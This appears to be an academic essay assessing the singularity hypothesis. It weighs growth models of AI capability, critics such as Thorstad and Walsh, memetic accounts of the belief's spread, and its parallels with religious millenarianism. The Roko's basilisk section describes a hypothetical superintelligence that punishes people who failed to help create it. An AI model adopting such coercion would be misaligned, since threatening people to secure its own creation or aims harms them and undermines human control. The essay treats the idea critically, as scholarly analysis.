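A simple equation helps to locate the disagreement. Let A be the capability of the best machines, and let it grow at the rate

dA/dt = cAᵏ

where t is time, c sets the overall pace, and k measures how strongly existing capability feeds back into further progress. Suppose A starts at 1 and c is 0.1. The units of time are arbitrary.

| k | Capability at t = 10 | Capability at t = 20 | Time to reach 1,000 |
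|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | about 612 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | about 69 |
| 1.5 | 4 | infinite | about 19.4 |

At k = 1, capability always grows by 10 per cent per unit of time, which is exponential growth. At k = 0.5, the growth rate falls as capability rises, and is down to 5 per cent when A reaches 4. At k = 1.5, the growth rate rises with capability, and is 20 per cent when A reaches 4. In that case A = 1/(1 − 0.05t)², which becomes infinite at t = 20. This pattern is called hyperbolic growth. Any k above 1 produces it, and A becomes infinite at t = 1/(c(k − 1)), which is t = 100 for k = 1.1.

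Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. People who expect an explosion therefore have to defend two claims, that k is high enough and that the process continues until machines far surpass people. Even at k = 0.5, growth in this equation has no ceiling, though it is very slow.

The value of k depends on how one measures capability. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line if one measures intelligence by its logarithm. Chalmers had already conceded this, and he limits his argument to measures that match what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent". Taking logarithms doesn't remove the infinite value at k = 1.5, though, because the logarithm of A also becomes infinite at t = 20.

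In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad reads Chalmers as defending only exponential growth, whereas most writers on the intelligence explosion have hyperbolic growth in mind. His reading is correct if every generation of machines takes equally long to design the next. But Chalmers also describes a case in which each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. If the first takes two years to design its successor, infinitely many generations fit into four years, as in Yudkowsky's sum about computer speeds. Faster designers can therefore push k above 1 even when each gain in intelligence is only proportional. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would cut this process short.

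In Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence*, growth is hyperbolic from the start. He sets the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equal to the design effort put into it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Effort grows with the system's intelligence, and the difficulty of each further unit of intelligence is inversely proportional to the system's intelligence, which gives k = 2. In his worked example, a system takes 7.5 months to double its intelligence. Its intelligence becomes infinite by month 18, about three days after passing a thousandfold increase.

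### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that intelligence is measurable and that machines may come close to the human level. But he denies that there is good reason to expect the growth of their intelligence to keep accelerating across several orders of magnitude. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 projected an infinite population in 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and by 2019 the United Nations expected the total to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

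One of Thorstad's reasons is that research gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The research effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies kept spending more. He argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so machines would face it too.

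The best reply accepts all of this and adds that an intelligence explosion would also multiply the researchers. Over the period the chip figures cover, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, at one doubling every two years, so each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If machines do the research and every doubling of hardware gives them 14 per cent more research capacity, growth stays exponential. If it gives them twice the capacity, k is about 1.8, slightly below the 2 that Bostrom got by assuming constant effort, and still high enough for an explosion.

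Thorstad's case depends more on his claim that intelligence lags far behind hardware. The number of transistors in the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power increased exponentially while performance improved in a roughly straight line. If research ability also rises by the same amount with each doubling of hardware, after ten such increases the next adds only 10 per cent, less than the 14 per cent needed, so growth slows.

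There are two good answers. First, a straight line in performance may reflect the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten. Second, twice the hardware can run twice as many copies of a machine researcher, even if no copy becomes more intelligent. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thinks that even without better algorithms, it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog.

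Thorstad invited believers to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially for a long time, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had done so. Measurements of AI progress since then are directly relevant to this challenge.

Copies of researchers can still run into bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. A million machine researchers might all have to wait for the same chip factory, or for experiments, as More had objected in 1998. This is probably the hardest of Thorstad's points to answer in general, because one slow part is enough to limit the whole process. Believers can reply that capable researchers would look for ways around the slow part, and that a tenfold speed-up would already be dramatic, although it would not be an explosion if it then stayed constant.

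Thorstad also expects physical limits to slow growth. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, they are hard to keep cool, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Hutter accepts that physics probably rules out infinite growth but thinks today's computers are extremely far from the limit. Turning the planet into the best possible computer would change the world beyond recognition, even if growth eventually stopped. This is a good reply to the claim that limits make a singularity impossible, but Thorstad claims only that obstacles along the way take time to overcome, which is compatible with a very high final limit.

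Thorstad's most convincing objections are to Chalmers's example of Turing. The example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth generation of self-improving machines. It also treats intelligence and the ability to design computers as the same thing, though some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. And the computers that Turing designed could not design anything, so they don't show that a designer can pass on design ability to a machine.

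These objections show that the key premise lacks support, not that it is false. In a working paper with the same title, Thorstad (2022) had called the growth assumptions "implausible". In the abstract of the published version, he calls them "undersupported", which fits his evidence better. Yet he also writes in that version that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial. His reasons do not establish this, since several depend on how research effort grows with computing power, which nobody has measured over the range in question.

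### Walsh's objections

In 2016, Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He therefore accepts AI+ and rejects only the runaway growth that is supposed to follow it. If people had superhuman machines but improved them slowly and painfully, many of Vinge's predictions would still come true without Good's intelligence explosion.

He begins with speed, adapting Vinge's example of a dog to remark that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This is a good answer to people who rely on Moore's law alone. It does not count against the proportionality thesis, because Chalmers counts a machine as more intelligent only if more than its speed has improved.

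Walsh also sees no reason why the human level should be a tipping point, since the history of science from Copernicus to Darwin suggests that people are less special than they think. Chalmers can agree, because he allows that self-improvement might begin with a system well below the human level, provided it can design a better one. Walsh answers that believers simply assume people are clever enough to build such a system. This is a fair criticism of Good. Chalmers does argue that people can build AI, but his arguments from brains and evolution don't show that this AI could start a runaway process.

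Walsh thinks one of his strongest objections is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. By 2016, deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but speech recognisers did nothing to improve deep learning. People had made every improvement to the algorithms. Humans also find it much easier to learn a skill than to become better at learning in general, and average scores on intelligence tests rose only slowly over the past century.

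Chalmers's paper offers a partial reply. The argument needs only some capacity that helps to increase itself, not intelligence in general, and programming ability is a plausible candidate. Software is also easier to modify than a brain. But believers then have to show that other abilities rise along with programming. Chalmers found this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the capacity to be happy, and he left open how far such links extend. Walsh's example of speech recognition describes the AI of 2016 and would lose its force if AI systems came to do much of the research that improves them.

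Walsh illustrates diminishing returns with the same kind of example as Chalmers, in which gains halve in each generation and so have a limited total. He also quotes the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who believed that understanding the mind requires ever more specialised knowledge, which puts a "complexity brake" on progress. Believers have to reply that better designers will find new methods when old ones run out. Chalmers thinks this is likely because the space of possible minds is so large and has so many routes through it, which gives believers a reason for hope but doesn't establish a value for k.

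Intelligence might also have an upper limit. Walsh admits there is no reason to think humans are close to it, but says there is equally little reason to think they are far below it. Chalmers has the stronger argument here. Human intelligence evolved recently, under constraints such as brain size and energy use, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped just short of the limit.

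Finally, Walsh notes that some problems grow so quickly in difficulty that even exponential progress cannot keep up, and that no computer can solve certain others at all. These limits apply to people as well as machines. To be superintelligent, a system only has to do much better than people at problems that have solutions or good approximations. Mathematical results about the hardest cases are little help in judging how much better it could do.

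### The charge of fideism

Bringsjord and Bringsjord reject the belief on different grounds in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, an abstract for a chapter they later wrote with Paul Bello. They class the Singularity with religious claims that are "weighty and unseen", meaning claims about something profound that nobody has yet observed. They recognise three views of how to justify such a belief. Rationalists demand a deductive proof or argument, and empiricists demand direct perception. Fideists believe without evidence, or even against it. The Bringsjords find that believers in the Singularity have neither a sound argument nor an observation, and conclude that these believers must be fideists.

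In their scheme, a strong rationalist needs a proof, while a moderate one needs at least one "evident" argument. Chalmers's argument is deductive in form, so the conclusion follows if the premises are true. But he says he has no knockdown arguments for the premises, and they are hardly evident. No one can perceive an event that hasn't happened, either. A probabilistic argument therefore fails every test except perhaps a relaxed version of the moderate one.

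Ordinary forecasts can't be proved or observed in advance either, but they don't have to rest on faith. A seismologist who expects a severe earthquake in Japan this century has evidence that makes it probable, so her belief fits none of the three categories.

A person can treat Chalmers's premises in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that she gives the first an 80 per cent chance, the second 80 per cent if the first is true, and the third 80 per cent if both are. She should then give the conclusion at least 51 per cent, absent defeaters. If she thinks there is an even chance that no defeater will intervene, the probability of reaching superintelligence by this route is about 26 per cent. Her numbers may be bad, and Thorstad would certainly object to the third, but she can give reasons for each and change them when the evidence changes, which a fideist has no need to do.

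Commenters in the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Charlie Stross* argued that if the Bringsjords have reasons to think the Singularity is improbable, they should present them. In the commenters' view, calling the believers fideists adds nothing, since people who offer arguments are not relying on faith, even when the arguments are bad.

In the collection of commentaries that Chalmers answered, Selmer Bringsjord argued that machines of ordinary computing power can never create machines of a more powerful mathematical class, so AI cannot lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replied that superintelligence doesn't require a more powerful class. Mice, apes, average people and Einstein may all fall within ordinary computation, and there is no sign that Einstein was near the limit of what such computation can achieve.

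In their abstract, the Bringsjords also cited observational evidence against the Singularity, which was that any bright toddler at the time used language far better than any computer. Computers now converse fluently, and this must be some evidence for the belief if the earlier failure was evidence against it. Fluent conversation is still a long way from an intelligence explosion, however.

The charge does fit the way some people hold the belief, though not the belief itself. Someone who is certain of a singularity in 2045 and cannot say what would change their mind is close to believing on faith alone, regardless of what arguments exist in journals.

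Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence is better, because evidence could in principle meet it. If the initial odds of an explosion are 1 to 999, observations a hundred times more likely if an explosion is coming than if it isn't raise its probability to about 9 per cent. A believer may object that these initial odds are too low, because great accelerations have happened before. Hutter cites Hanson's estimate that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. The initial odds can't be proved, so choosing them takes judgement.

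### Different verdicts on the same premises

Chalmers sorted the 26 commentaries on his paper by their conclusions. About four fully supported a singularity, about eleven leaned towards it or discussed it with sympathy, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected it. Expertise doesn't explain the split, because there were AI researchers on both sides. Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber were among the supporters, and Drew McDermott and Igor Aleksander were among those who rejected it.

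They all had Chalmers's argument in front of them, but none examined the proportionality thesis, which he thought his case might largely depend on. Four of the seven firm sceptics did not really engage with his arguments. They may have had good reasons, such as long experience of failed promises in AI or a different view of how far ahead anyone can forecast. But if people can reach a firm opinion without examining the most doubtful premise, a list of premises cannot explain why they hold that opinion.

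Chalmers disliked explanations of this other kind when they were about him. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested seven motives for Chalmers's views on consciousness, including faith and fame, and Chalmers replied that many people who could not have those motives share his reasons. The reply is a fair defence of the reasons, but it doesn't explain why they persuade Chalmers and not Dennett, or why one reader finds the example of Turing suggestive and another finds it almost worthless. Chalmers also recalls that the intelligence explosion felt like his own idea when he was a graduate student in the early 1990s, though he now thinks he probably got it from other people.

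## The second account: a meme complex

If Chalmers picked up the idea of an intelligence explosion from other people and forgot the source, his arguments explain why he kept the idea but not how he got it. Memeticists study how people get ideas. They treat culture as evolving through copying, and they ask which features of an idea lead people to remember it and pass it on.

### Copying, variation and selection

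The biologist Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) to show that Darwin's theory applies to more than genes. The psychologist Susan Blackmore explains in *Gene and Meme* (2024) that evolution follows wherever things are copied, the copies vary, and some variants leave more copies than others. A joke evolves this way because people retell it, change the wording and forget the versions that don't get a laugh. The version still going around after many retellings is therefore one that people like to tell.

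Memeticists call memes selfish, which means only that an idea can spread without benefiting the people who hold it. Blackmore's grimmest example is the witch persecutions, in which courts executed an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 people. Steije Hofhuis and Maarten Boudry looked for anyone who had gained from the mass trials in the German city of Trier. They found that the trials were expensive, the persecutors made no money and whole communities suffered. They concluded that beliefs about witches had developed into a form that spread very well but benefited nobody.

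The memes in a meme complex, or memeplex, help each other to spread. For instance, Chvaja (2020) explains in *Why Did Memetics Fail?* that some include an instruction to pass them on, which memeticists call "evangelism". The instruction is useless without something worth passing on, and even an interesting doctrine may not spread if nobody feels obliged to mention it.

Some invented numbers show how the parts can help each other. Suppose each believer tells ten people, a tenth of them accept the idea, and half of those keep it long enough to tell others. Each believer then produces 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 new active believers, and the idea dies out. A duty to recruit might raise the number told to 18, an attractive promise might raise acceptance to 15 per cent, and a good answer to doubters might raise retention to 80 per cent. Any one of these changes alone still leaves fewer than one new active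 believer per believer (0.9, 0.75 or 0.8). All three together give 2.16, and the idea spreads.

A meme can also be part of a complex without helping the complex spread. The Extropians' version of the Singularity came with free-market economics and electronic money, but many later people believed in the Singularity without either. So finding a feature in a popular belief doesn't show that the feature made it popular.

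### Who had the idea alone?

Copying explains less if people keep arriving at an idea by themselves. In *origin of ideas, civilization, reading list*, Cahoon (2001) asked the Extropians list how many members felt they had come up with the singularity on their own. He felt that he had, and he had been surprised to find an organization based largely on the concept. His version, which Anders Sandberg quoted in a reply, was almost exactly Good's. However, Cahoon wasn't much concerned with how fast the cycle of improvement would run or whether anyone could predict it.

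In nine messages from five people, nobody else claimed to have come up with the idea independently. Dan Clemmensen traced his belief to Vinge's novels. Harvey Newstrom thought the idea took little inventing, since every generation expects a final and incomprehensible change, and Mark Walker called transhumanism a minor variant of Plato's and Aristotle's hope of becoming godlike. These five people happened to write in, so they are not a representative sample of believers. Cahoon may also have forgotten a source, as Chalmers probably did.

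Cahoon compared the idea with natural selection, which he thought someone would almost surely have discovered without Darwin and Wallace. Separate discovery can be a sign that an idea is correct, but many people have also independently designed perpetual-motion machines. Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus on population and had years of observations to work from. When people reach the same idea separately, they probably started from similar materials, and their agreement is only as reliable as those materials. Cahoon conceded the next day that nobody could say for certain where innovations come from.

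Blackmore reports an objection to memetics from the anthropologist Dan Sperber that applies here. If people copy a slightly wonky five-pointed star, each working from the previous person's drawing, the drawings drift towards a regular star, because people recognise the shape and draw the one they already know. Sperber concludes that they are producing the star again rather than copying it. Dawkins sees the same drift as a way of keeping copies accurate. If Cahoon's memory is right, Good's argument resembles the star, because a reader given only a hint about machines that design machines can supply the rest.

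Nobody given only a hint could come up with the year 2045, the word "singularity", or a duty to work towards it. People learn these from other people. Copying therefore explains the belief system around the hypothesis much better than it explains the hypothesis itself.

### The belief in parts

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) lists nine principles for people who want to bring about a singularity. A memeticist could find most of this belief system in that one document, and several of the principles correspond to parts that should help a belief spread.

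The promise is an end to death and suffering. Under the heading "Apotheosis", Yudkowsky described endless growth for every human being, in a life "without bound, without end". He noted that 150,000 people die every day, and wrote that working to stop all of these deaths had freed him from the ordinary guilt of living in a rich country. He insisted that this was a hope and could never be a promise. He also wrote that this is how he got into the subject, which is evidence that it attracted people, but further down he gives a different "ultimate reason", that there must be deep arguments no human has yet discovered. One commentator in Hanson's 1998 debate believed in a coming singularity because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". Clemmensen, by contrast, had stopped thinking about life after a singularity and compared such speculation to asking about heaven or hell. Cryonics offers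 a similar promise, and its supporters used the same mailing list, yet it has remained tiny, so the promise may attract some people but can't explain much by itself.

In the *Principles*, the main threat is a war fought with nanotechnology, and superintelligence would save people from it. Yudkowsky argued that someone would sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that an intelligence can at least have a conscience. After he turned to Friendly AI, superintelligence became the main threat. He had an argument for the change, though a memeticist might say that the belief needed a danger and that one served as well as another. The best evidence that the threat helped the belief spread is that Altman recommended *Superintelligence*, a book largely about danger, before OpenAI's launch. This suggests that a warning could reach people who had never been interested in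 a mailing list about immortality.

Clemmensen's account suggests that a near date can make the singularity feel urgent and personal, though it is only one man's recollection. He read Vinge in 1980 and began thinking in his terms, but he didn't consider timescales until he found Sandberg's website in 1995. He then decided that the singularity was highly likely before 2006 and almost certain before 2015, and that only a catastrophe across all of civilization could stop it before 2020. It was no longer an abstract philosophical event, he wrote, but "well within my personal planning horizon". He soon described himself as living in the last period of human history and wanting to speed up its end. Near dates are also a liability, since all three of his have passed, and the Singularity Institute did well without setting one.

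The duty to recruit is harder to find. Yudkowsky's principle of Activism requires people to act, and his principle of Independence holds that the last Singularitarian alive would carry on alone. But believers did recruit. One stated purpose of the *Principles* was to give outsiders a simple summary. Sandberg recalled in 2001 that radical ideas about the future had been hard to "sell" and that most of the effort had gone into convincing people that nanotechnology or cryonics was even possible. One LessWrong commenter thought it was a bad idea for humans to build nanotechnology, but admitted to writing about it to attract people who considered it important. None of these writers reported how many people they had won over.

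Finally, believers have answers to doubters. When Walker compared transhumanism with Greek philosophy, Clemmensen replied that the concept of the singularity was "grounded in science, not philosophy" and was a simple extrapolation from well-understood phenomena. Sandberg, who was no sceptic, told him that the phenomena were neither simple nor well understood. Yudkowsky argued more cleverly that anyone who disputes the supreme importance of intelligence is using an argument that earlier people had not yet invented. The doubter therefore admits that those people would have got the matter wrong for lack of it, which turns the objection into support for Yudkowsky's view. Such answers probably do more to keep believers than to win new ones.

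Good's 1965 paper is a problem for this analysis. It already had a promise, a date and a claim about human survival, yet it produced no movement for a generation. These features may help a belief spread, but they are not enough without something like the mailing lists.

### Shaping the meme

Believers applied memetics to themselves long before their critics did. Keith Henson, an engineer who had co-founded a society to promote space colonies and later wrote on the Extropians list, began publishing essays about memes in 1987. He hoped that understanding memes would help people resist dangerous ones. Dawkins credited him with the word "memeoid", which means someone so taken over by a meme that their own survival stops mattering to them. The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, has written of a "technoutopian meme-plex".

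Yudkowsky went further and used the theory to design his *Principles*, which he wrote to make the community more cohesive, to strengthen people's commitments and, "to some extent, to shape Singularitarians by shaping the meme". In redefining "Singularitarian", he also assigned percentages to how actively a person worked for the event. Helping when an opportunity came up counted as 25 per cent, looking for opportunities as 50, and planning and creating them as 80.

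Yudkowsky also wanted to keep the meme "clean". A singularity had to be a natural event that people bring about with technology. People who identified it with Armageddon were welcome to help, but they were to keep the two terms separate and preferably mention their religious view only once. He warned that "the meme will disintegrate" if the word covered anything else. He excluded anyone who wanted a private singularity that left the rest of humanity behind.

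Scientists protect their technical terms too, so much of this is ordinary good practice. The *Principles* also tell readers that nobody has authority over them, that the principles are not articles of faith, and that "That's stupid" must take priority over ideology. A memeticist could answer that permission to doubt would attract sceptical programmers, but if obedience and independence both count as helping a belief spread, nothing the document could have contained would count against the theory.

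The *Principles* had limited success as design, because people copied the word "Singularity" without its meaning. In 2001 Yudkowsky complained that people were confusing Vinge's Singularity with a graph of world population that went to infinity in 2029. The graph had nothing to do with greater intelligence, but people confused the two because it was a forecast with an infinity in it.

Memetics has its own version of the belief. In *Memes and the Singularity*, a post on a sceptics' blog, Steven Novella points out how closely Blackmore's later work resembles Kurzweil's. She argues that computers are starting to copy, vary and select information without a human brain in between. If so, that information would be a third replicator, after genes and memes. She gave Google's search engine as an example and tentatively suggested the name "temes". Novella found the idea interesting but fuzzy, because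 people still supply the context and use the information, and it would be hard to tell when a third replicator had emerged. In a comment below the post, the political scientist Craig Simon described memes as a central concept of transhumanist ideology. As he describes that ideology, it holds that the most successful memes would lead people to build better hosts for them and would then no longer need people.

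### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a LessWrong member called Roko posted an argument that other people named after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills with a look. Roko argued that a future superintelligence that does immense good would have done more if people had built it sooner. It might adopt a policy of punishing those who knew this and didn't help, because the prospect of punishment would have given them a reason to. The policy could not influence anyone who had never thought of it, so it would apply only to people who had, and reading the argument would put you in danger.

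Yudkowsky responded angrily, deleted the post and banned the subject for about five years. He later said he had never believed the argument, but thought someone who did believe it should not have published it. One objection is that once the machine exists, punishing people cannot change when it was built, so the machine gains nothing by carrying out the threat. Roko relied on disputed theories of rational choice under which an agent may have reason to carry out such a threat anyway. Even under those theories, people can adopt their own policy of ignoring threats.

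The basilisk combines a threat with a duty to act, but anyone who takes it seriously has a strong reason not to tell others, so it should have disappeared quickly. Instead the ban made people curious, journalists retold the story, and the basilisk is now probably better known than any argument in Chalmers's paper. This fits memetics well, since the idea's merits had very little to do with its success. It also shows that counting how often an idea is copied can overstate how many people believe it, because most people who passed the basilisk on thought it was silly.

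### The charge of parasitism

The use of memetics to attack the belief also comes from LessWrong. One commenter, rwallace, wrote that he had watched the idea of the Singularity change from "a harmless, even inspiring fantasy" into a "parasite meme" that might destroy the whole future of intelligent life. He thought that in many cases no amount of evidence could dislodge it. In his view, it got past people's ethical defences because those who spread it were honest and meant well, and the main remaining defence was people's habit of not acting on such beliefs. In 2015 another commenter described a "singulatarian complex" that included radical life extension and nanotechnology. He called it a chimera whose existence as a memeplex "is explained primarily by sociological factors".

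In an exchange about the charge of immunity, Rwallace asked what would count as evidence against the Singularity. Another member listed about ten possible advantages of digital minds and what would count against each. For example, evidence that nobody could speed up a single chain of computation would count against an advantage in raw speed. Rwallace replied that this had happened some years before. But the member had also said that one would have to show a deep physical limit, and that ruling out a rapid takeover would require strong evidence against several advantages at once. Rwallace objected that no series of observations could ever meet this standard. He was right about the standard, but it is a standard for ruling the claim out. Evidence can make a claim less probable without ruling it out, and a believer who accepts this is not immune to evidence.

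Calling a belief a parasite takes more evidence than the stubbornness of its believers. Hofhuis and Boudry could argue for a parasitic belief in Trier because they had looked for people who gained from it and found none. Belief in the Singularity has brought some people money, careers and influence, so the memeticist would first have to rule out ordinary explanations for its success.

Rwallace's own position also has the parts of a successful meme. It includes a threat to all intelligent life and a duty to make technological progress as fast as possible. It is also urgent, because he thought conditions for progress were unusually good and might not last. He may have been right, but if these parts discredit a belief, they discredit his as well.

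### What the debunking argument can show

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief lacks support because what caused it has no connection with its truth. It differs from the genetic fallacy, which is calling a claim false because of where it came from. A person who expects rain only because a horoscope predicted it has no good reason to expect it, but it may still rain.

The spread of the belief may be very weak evidence that it is true. If it had a 0.6 probability of spreading if true and 0.5 if false, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2. A reader who gave the belief a 10 per cent chance of being true would raise that to just under 12 per cent.

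If the belief would spread equally well whether it were true or false, its success is not evidence either way, and the reader stays at 10 per cent. The debunking argument could take her lower only if the belief were more likely to spread if it were false. The argument is therefore strong against someone who believes in a singularity mainly because so many clever people do, but weak against someone who has worked through Chalmers's premises and finds them probable.

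It matters how the clever people came to agree. If ten people reached the idea independently, and each case was 1.2 times as likely if the idea was true, the combined ratio would be 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, which would raise 10 per cent to about 41. If nine of them copied the tenth, the ratio stays at 1.2 and the probability at about 12 per cent. Cahoon's question was therefore a good one to ask, and the answers he got suggest mostly copying. (The higher figure also assumes that the ten had no common source of error, and people who grew up on the same science fiction may well have had one.)

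Selection also affects which arguments people hear. If believers repeat the persuasive arguments and leave out the awkward objections, the case will seem impressive even if it is bad. Readers can correct for this by looking for objections, and there are many in Hanson's debate and the commentaries on Chalmers.

Rwallace suspected, more specifically, that the Singularity makes too good a story. He argued that people should distrust predictions in which heroes avert a great danger, especially when they themselves are the heroes. If such stories are false more often than other forecasts, that is a reason to start with an estimate below 10 per cent. Another commenter replied that the full-strength Singularity has inspired rather little fiction, and nothing to match Robert Heinlein's many stories about space colonization. Vinge's original complaint, that he could not write stories set after the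 event, supports this reply. But the run-up to a singularity still makes a good story, and believers can see themselves in that part.

True theories are memes as well. Blackmore counts scientific theories among the memeplexes, along with religions and conspiracy theories. The 1980s warning about the ozone layer was correct, and it contained a threat, a need for haste, a duty to act and answers to industry's doubts. Disbelief in the singularity also spreads by copying. People have surely repeated the catchy phrase "The Rapture of the Nerds" without reading I. J. Good.

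### Memetics as a science

The debunker also needs memetics to be a reliable theory, and the field's record is poor. Bruce Edmonds, an editor of the *Journal of Memetics*, warned in *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics* (2002) that the field would be "selected out" unless it soon showed it could be more than a conceptual framework. The journal, which began in 1997, closed in 2005 because it received too few good papers. *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015) recalls Edmonds's farewell article, in which he blamed the analogy between memes and genes, and judges that his remarks still held ten years later.

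Chvaja counts 41 original studies in the journal's whole run. Memetics' rival, the theory of gene-culture coevolution, started in the same decade and flourished. Researchers in that field treat the capacity for culture as a biological adaptation. They derived predictions from this, such as that people will copy whoever is most successful, and tested them in laboratories. Memeticists spent their effort debating what a meme is. Some located memes in the brain, others in pots, books and songs, and they never agreed.

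Blackmore thinks many of these objections miss the point. She counts whatever people copy as a meme, so for her memes obviously exist, and they need not come in neat units or resemble genes in detail. She thinks the important question is whether the concept is useful. This defence is sensible, but it makes "the Singularity is a meme" a very weak statement, since it means only that people got the idea from one another. Chvaja reports that in 2019 Blackmore wondered whether memetics differed from other theories of cultural evolution, and wrote that if it didn't, she might as well give it up.

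### What the account would have to predict

The memetic account only redescribes the belief's spread unless it can predict which versions will spread. An experimenter could test this with two versions of Good's argument that differ only in whether they give a near date. One person would read a version and retell it from memory to a second, who would retell it to a third, and so on. If the near date helps, the dated version should survive more retellings and persuade more people at the end of the chain than the undated one. If it makes no difference, the date spreads along with the argument without helping it.

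Researchers could run a similar test on real believers using the old mailing lists. They could rate messages for promise, threat and urgency without seeing the replies, then check whether high-scoring messages were answered and quoted more often than low-scoring ones that made the same argument. They would have to control for each message's author, because gene-culture theorists would expect people to copy Kurzweil or Thiel regardless of which version of the belief either man held.

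It would be harder to separate catchiness from evidence. If the belief spreads mainly because its parts are catchy, its popularity should rise with new books and slogans and depend little on what machines can do. If people are responding to evidence, it should rise after advances in AI and fall when progress stalls. Evidence could explain why the Singularity outgrew cryonics, since computers have visibly improved and nobody has revived a frozen person. But catchiness could also explain it, because the Singularity involves a threat to everyone and cryonics doesn't. To separate the two, a survey would have to follow the same people through the release of a famous book and a surprising new machine, and ask them each time what had changed their minds.

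## The third account: a religion in secular form

In Hanson's 1998 debate, the novelist David Brin found the alternative to a singularity "simply too awful to accept". He pointed out that weapons of mass destruction were spreading to more nations, groups and individuals, and thought people would need far more wisdom to survive them. He was arguing that either a singularity or a disaster is coming. Brin added that education and good sense in the West had never been higher, which is some reason to expect the better outcome, but by his own account he believed in it because he could not accept the alternative.

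In the same comment, Brin called the Singularity the latest form of "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state of being through knowledge and skill. He wrote that Marxists, Freudians, eugenicists and enthusiasts for nuclear power had shared this hope, and that it often came with contempt for ordinary society. Max More, who expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", thought the Singularity was attractive partly because it combined technological excitement with Christian hopes for the end of the world. People inside the movement were comparing the belief with religion before most scholars of religion had noticed it.

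Someone who calls the belief religious may mean that it resembles religious beliefs in content, that it descends from them historically, or that it does for its holders what religion does for other people, such as consoling them about death. Each claim needs its own evidence. A belief could resemble Christian prophecy by coincidence, and a forecast about computers could comfort someone who has never heard of the prophecy.

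### A new world and new bodies

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular science books about robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both he found people who feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. The roboticist Hans Moravec fits this description well. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he looked forward to a "postbiological" future in which people escape their slow, mortal bodies by copying their minds into machines.

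Popular science books are a biased sample, though, because authors save their boldest speculation for them and most AI researchers never write one. For his 2010 book, Geraci added fieldwork at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute and in the online world Second Life. This brought him closer to ordinary researchers and users, but the religious pattern is still clearest in a few authors, above all Moravec and Kurzweil.

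The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compared Kurzweil's 2005 book in more detail with the work of three evangelical authors, Hal Lindsey, Rick Warren and Rob Bell, whose combined sales may exceed 100 million copies. Lindsey expected the Rapture, in which Christ takes living believers up from the earth, followed by seven years of tribulation, a thousand years of peace and a new creation. Kurzweil divided the history of the universe into six epochs, with the Singularity at the end of the fifth. Both men expected great changes to begin within a generation and to come in distinct stages that people could know in advance. Both also expected matter to be transformed. In Lindsey's account, Christ takes the atoms of the galaxy apart and reassembles them, while in Kurzweil's, intelligence reorganizes matter so that it can compute.

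Cole-Turner also found large differences. Lindsey thought technology mostly made things worse and gave people almost no part in bringing about the new world, whereas Kurzweil thought human inventions start the process. Kurzweil's godlike intelligence appears only at the end, while the Christian God exists from the beginning. Warren and Bell resemble Kurzweil much less than Lindsey does on dates and stages. Warren thinks it futile to speculate about dates, and Bell describes heaven and hell largely as conditions that people create for themselves. But Cole-Turner finds Kurzweil closer to Warren and Bell than to Lindsey in his confidence that the power behind the change is good.

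Cole-Turner's comparison covers four authors chosen for their influence, and anyone who compares long books about the future will find some similarities. The comparison would be more convincing if he had first listed the features of a religion and then applied the list to other forecasts too, such as warnings about climate change or nuclear war. If those forecasts matched the list as well as Kurzweil's does, the resemblance would come from talking about large dangers and hopes in general. Religious vocabulary is even weaker evidence. National Catholic Reporter describes the language of Silicon Valley as increasingly religious and quotes several leading figures, but physicists also talk about a "God particle" without meaning anything religious.

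James Hughes classes belief in the Singularity as millenarian, meaning that it expects an imminent, total and collective transformation of the world. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, Hughes (2008) argued that such beliefs need not involve anything supernatural. Revolutionary socialists and fascists had the same impulses but appealed to science, the nation or the state instead of prophecy. The strong forms of belief in the Singularity clearly fit this definition. But if Marxism fits it too, "millenarian" describes the size and speed of the change that people expect and does not imply that they are practising a religion.

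### Did the belief come from Christianity?

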